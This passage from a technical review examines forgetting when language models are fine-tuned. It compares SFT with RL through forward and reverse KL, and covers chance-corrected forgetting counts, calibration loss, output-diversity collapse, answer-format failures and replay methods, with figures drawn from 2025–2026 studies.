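Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar advantage for RL in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT answers came from a larger model, with the wrong ones removed. For the two largest models, the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, both in percentage points:

| Model and method | Arithmetic puzzles | General knowledge | Instruction following |
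|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RL | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

The result seems odd given which direction of KL divergence each method minimises. SFT minimises forward KL, which is mode-covering because it heavily penalises omitting part of the target distribution. RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking because it penalises output that is unlikely under the target but only mildly penalises omissions.

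When a single normal distribution is fitted to a target with two equal peaks of variance 1, at −3 and 3, the best fit under forward KL has mean 0 and variance 10. It covers both peaks but has 28 times the target's density at the midpoint between them. A model that matches only one peak has a forward KL of 8.3 nats but a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats. This suggests that mode-seeking training, which minimizes reverse KL, should forget more, because dropping an old peak adds little to its loss.

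Chen and colleagues simulated training a model whose distribution had only one peak. The model started on an old peak and trained until its overlap with a new one had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with forward KL reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.64, while training with reverse KL reduced it by 0.70.

The order of the two losses changed when the model had two peaks. At the start, three quarters of its output was near the old peak at −3, and the other quarter was near a second peak at 0.5, which had a new target at 3.5. For the same gain on the new target, forward KL reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second peak to its target and left the old one largely intact. The lost overlap under forward KL is an instance of mass forgetting, because training only on examples of the new target raises the second peak's share above a quarter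 and so reduces the old peak's share.

Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak case because they already produce many kinds of answer. The simulation supports this only when the new behaviour is close to one the model already has. When they increased the distance between the second peak and its target from 4 to 6, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

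### Where the divergence predicts poorly

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in their language models between forgetting and the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues recommend, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation. RL on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 nats in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and lowered its other scores by 0.9 points. SFT on the model's own correct answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 nats but lowered its other scores by 14.0 points. The divergences appear to be totals over whole answers, because SFT on the puzzles gave values of roughly 800 to 1,250 nats. That would make them hard to compare between tasks with short and long answers.

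The second of those runs is also a problem for the theory. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the original model's correct answers come from the always-correct distribution nearest to that model, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. The run caused more than that, and one likely reason is that training used at most five sampled answers per prompt, for two passes. A model can fit those particular answers without matching the distribution they came from. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting.

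A divergence measured on new prompts can also miss changes in behaviour on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that limiting this divergence prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

### Counting lost answers

A model's average accuracy can rise even when it gets many questions wrong that it used to get right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they therefore count the questions that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right.

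Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 720 afterwards. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. But if 120 wrong answers became right, then 100 right answers became wrong, so raw forgetting is 10 percent of all questions.

Some of those 100 may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either has the answer or picks one of the k options at random, independently before and after training. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then one lucky one on average, and the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

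F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after)/(k − 1),

where a is accuracy. In the example this is 0.30 × 0.28/3, or 2.8 percent, which leaves 7.2 percent as forgetting. The model had real answers to only 60 percent of the questions at the start, because 10 of its 70 points came from luck, so it has lost 12 percent of what it had.

The correction does not cover all the randomness. Harmon and colleagues had the models sample their answers instead of decoding greedily, so a model can answer the same question differently even without any training between runs. In an extreme case, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right on every question would go from right to wrong on 21 percent of them between two runs. The correction would subtract 3 points, leaving 18 points of apparent forgetting in an unchanged model. Repeating the test on the original model would measure this effect.

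One study compared almost 30 pairs of released models before and after training, using 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved considerably. Patterns were similar for SFT and RL. The models also differed in their data and starting points, so this result doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, but it suggests that the choice between SFT and RL may matter less in practice than those experiments imply.

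### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score measures it as the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

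In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method called FINCH. They prove an upper bound on how much a training step can damage performance on old tasks. The main term of this bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH therefore divides the learning rate by that square root, so a batch with four times the loss gets half the rate.

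In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on facts about 200 invented authors, reaching 83.5 percent accuracy with SFT and 83.3 percent with FINCH. SFT lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while FINCH raised it by 0.1. The FINCH model therefore showed no forgetting by average accuracy, but its Brier score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, worsened by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.7 for SFT.

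The FINCH result is better evidence than the SFT result of a calibration loss separate from the loss of accuracy. SFT also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points, and answers that became wrong while confidence stayed high could explain nearly all of the change in its Brier score. FINCH lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, too little to explain a 9.1-point change in Brier score unless many other answers also changed. However, the model wrote its confidence as a number when asked, so training may have changed how it reports confidence more than the probabilities it gives to its answers.

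Classifiers can lose calibration too, so a test closer to the standard for generators is whether a language model can sample from a known distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They drew 1,000 numbers for each of many requests, such as one for a random value from a particular Poisson distribution, and compared them with the correct distribution. Fine-tuning on such requests typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four, even for types of distribution that were not in the training data, but the same training sometimes made the model worse at arithmetic reasoning.

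### Less varied answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through three training routes. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average variety over 15 tasks as a percentage of the original model's:

| Route | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
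|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning examples from two larger models) | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct (broader data) | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (RL alone) | – | – | 93 |

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Think route raised accuracy from 56 to 93 percent, while the answers became nearly identical in meaning. On creative writing, an automatic judge preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the original model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the stories were 63 percent less varied. The models still used varied wording, so a count of different phrases would not have shown the loss of variety.

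RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it changed less, so its 93 percent is uncertain evidence that RL preserves more. Its versions scored 49 to 61 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the original model, and its stories won only about half their comparisons. When RL followed SFT in the Instruct route, it removed variety equal to 37 percent of the original model's on GSM8K.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent of the drop remained, compared with only 38 percent on a set of programming problems.

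A narrower range of answers matters when a user can sample several and keep the best. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each of two problems, so its pass@10 is above 99 percent. After training, it solves one problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 40 to 45 percent, but its average pass@10 has fallen to about 50 percent.

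*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of narrowing in Gemma-2-2B, whose solutions to GSM8K problems increasingly converged on a single line of reasoning as SFT continued. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in RL-trained models, whose pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with single-attempt accuracy.

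Fine-tuning sometimes lowers pass@k less than single-attempt accuracy. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT on mixed data lowered Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics test from 69.5 to 51.6 percent, but lowered its pass@16 only from 89.4 to 85.8 percent. Given more attempts, the model could still solve many of the problems it seemed to have forgotten how to solve.

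Wang and colleagues trace the loss of alternatives to cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the one token in the training text and lowers every other, including some that were equally probable under the original model. But a training set with many examples also contains those alternatives. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found in all their experiments that with more data from a target population, the variety of a model's answers moved toward that of the population, even though some models had started out too varied. The narrowing therefore seems to depend on the amount and variety of the training data, and is not an unavoidable effect of cross-entropy.

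If developers want short, uniform answers, a narrower output distribution is what the model was supposed to learn, which makes it harder to call the loss of variety forgetting. The loss counts as forgetting when the model can no longer produce the old variety in settings where users still want it.

### Answers in the wrong form

Forgetting can also look severe because a model has stopped answering in the expected way. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) used short questions and answers to teach new facts from technical and biomedical documents to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, which they scored by the likelihood of each option.

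The fine-tuned models had learned to answer briefly, and their typical response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. On a set of reasoning problems, the scoring program could not extract a result from 45 percent of answers, up from 6 percent. Such answers count as wrong in the accuracy score, whether or not the model could still solve the problem.

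Harmon and colleagues had the same difficulty with some models trained on programming data, which answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter, or put the answer inside code. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for repeated edits to a model's facts, adds a fluency score to its right-or-wrong marks to detect text that has degenerated.

*InstructReplay* reduces forgetting with a form of generative replay. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions. During fine-tuning, the new model also learns to match the original model's probabilities at every token of those answers. This reduced the average drop in score across all five benchmarks from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as they did without replay. Another version trained on the answers as ordinary text. Its scores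 dropped by 3.1 points with the original model's own answers and by 7.5 points with the answers supplied by the instruction collection.

### Does text generation forget less than image generation?

Zhang and colleagues attributed the lower forgetting in text generation to its similarity to classification. But language models usually differ from the image generators in these studies in other ways.

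One difference is that language-model experiments usually start from a model pretrained on a vast amount of text, while many of the image experiments train a generator from scratch on a few classes. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the pretrained Stable Diffusion forgot only mildly. But pretraining does not guarantee mild forgetting in language models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge initially preferred Llama 3.1 8B's conversational answers to GPT-4's 41.6 percent of the time. This fell to zero after supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

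The models differ just as much in scale. An 8-billion-parameter language model is more than 200 times the size of the diffusion model that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, but Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Size is also not enough to predict how much a model forgets. *CFA* (2026) reports RL on a 4-billion-parameter model that processes both text and images. The model's worst drop was only about 1 to 2 points after training on navigation, but between 25 and 39 points after training on medical questions or puzzles.

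Larger models can also produce less varied output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by instruction-tuned models and their base versions. The instruction-tuned models' stories were much less varied, and in most of the tests their variety declined further as model size increased.

The choice of metric may matter most. In *InstructReplay*, the same fine-tuned models lost 35 points when tested on writing answers but almost nothing when tested on ranking them. Similarly, Zając and colleagues' image diffusion model stopped generating digits it had learned earlier, although the likelihood it assigned to real examples of them barely changed. Studies of image generators mostly evaluate generated samples, while many language benchmarks only compare the likelihoods of a few options, so language models can appear to forget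 less than image generators even when the underlying damage is similar.

Replay worked in *InstructReplay*, but that does not show that forgetting is easier to prevent in text than in images. A pretrained language model already writes good answers to replay, whereas a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10 has to learn from its own flawed pictures. A fair comparison would need to use text and image generators of similar size and pretraining, and judge both by their outputs.
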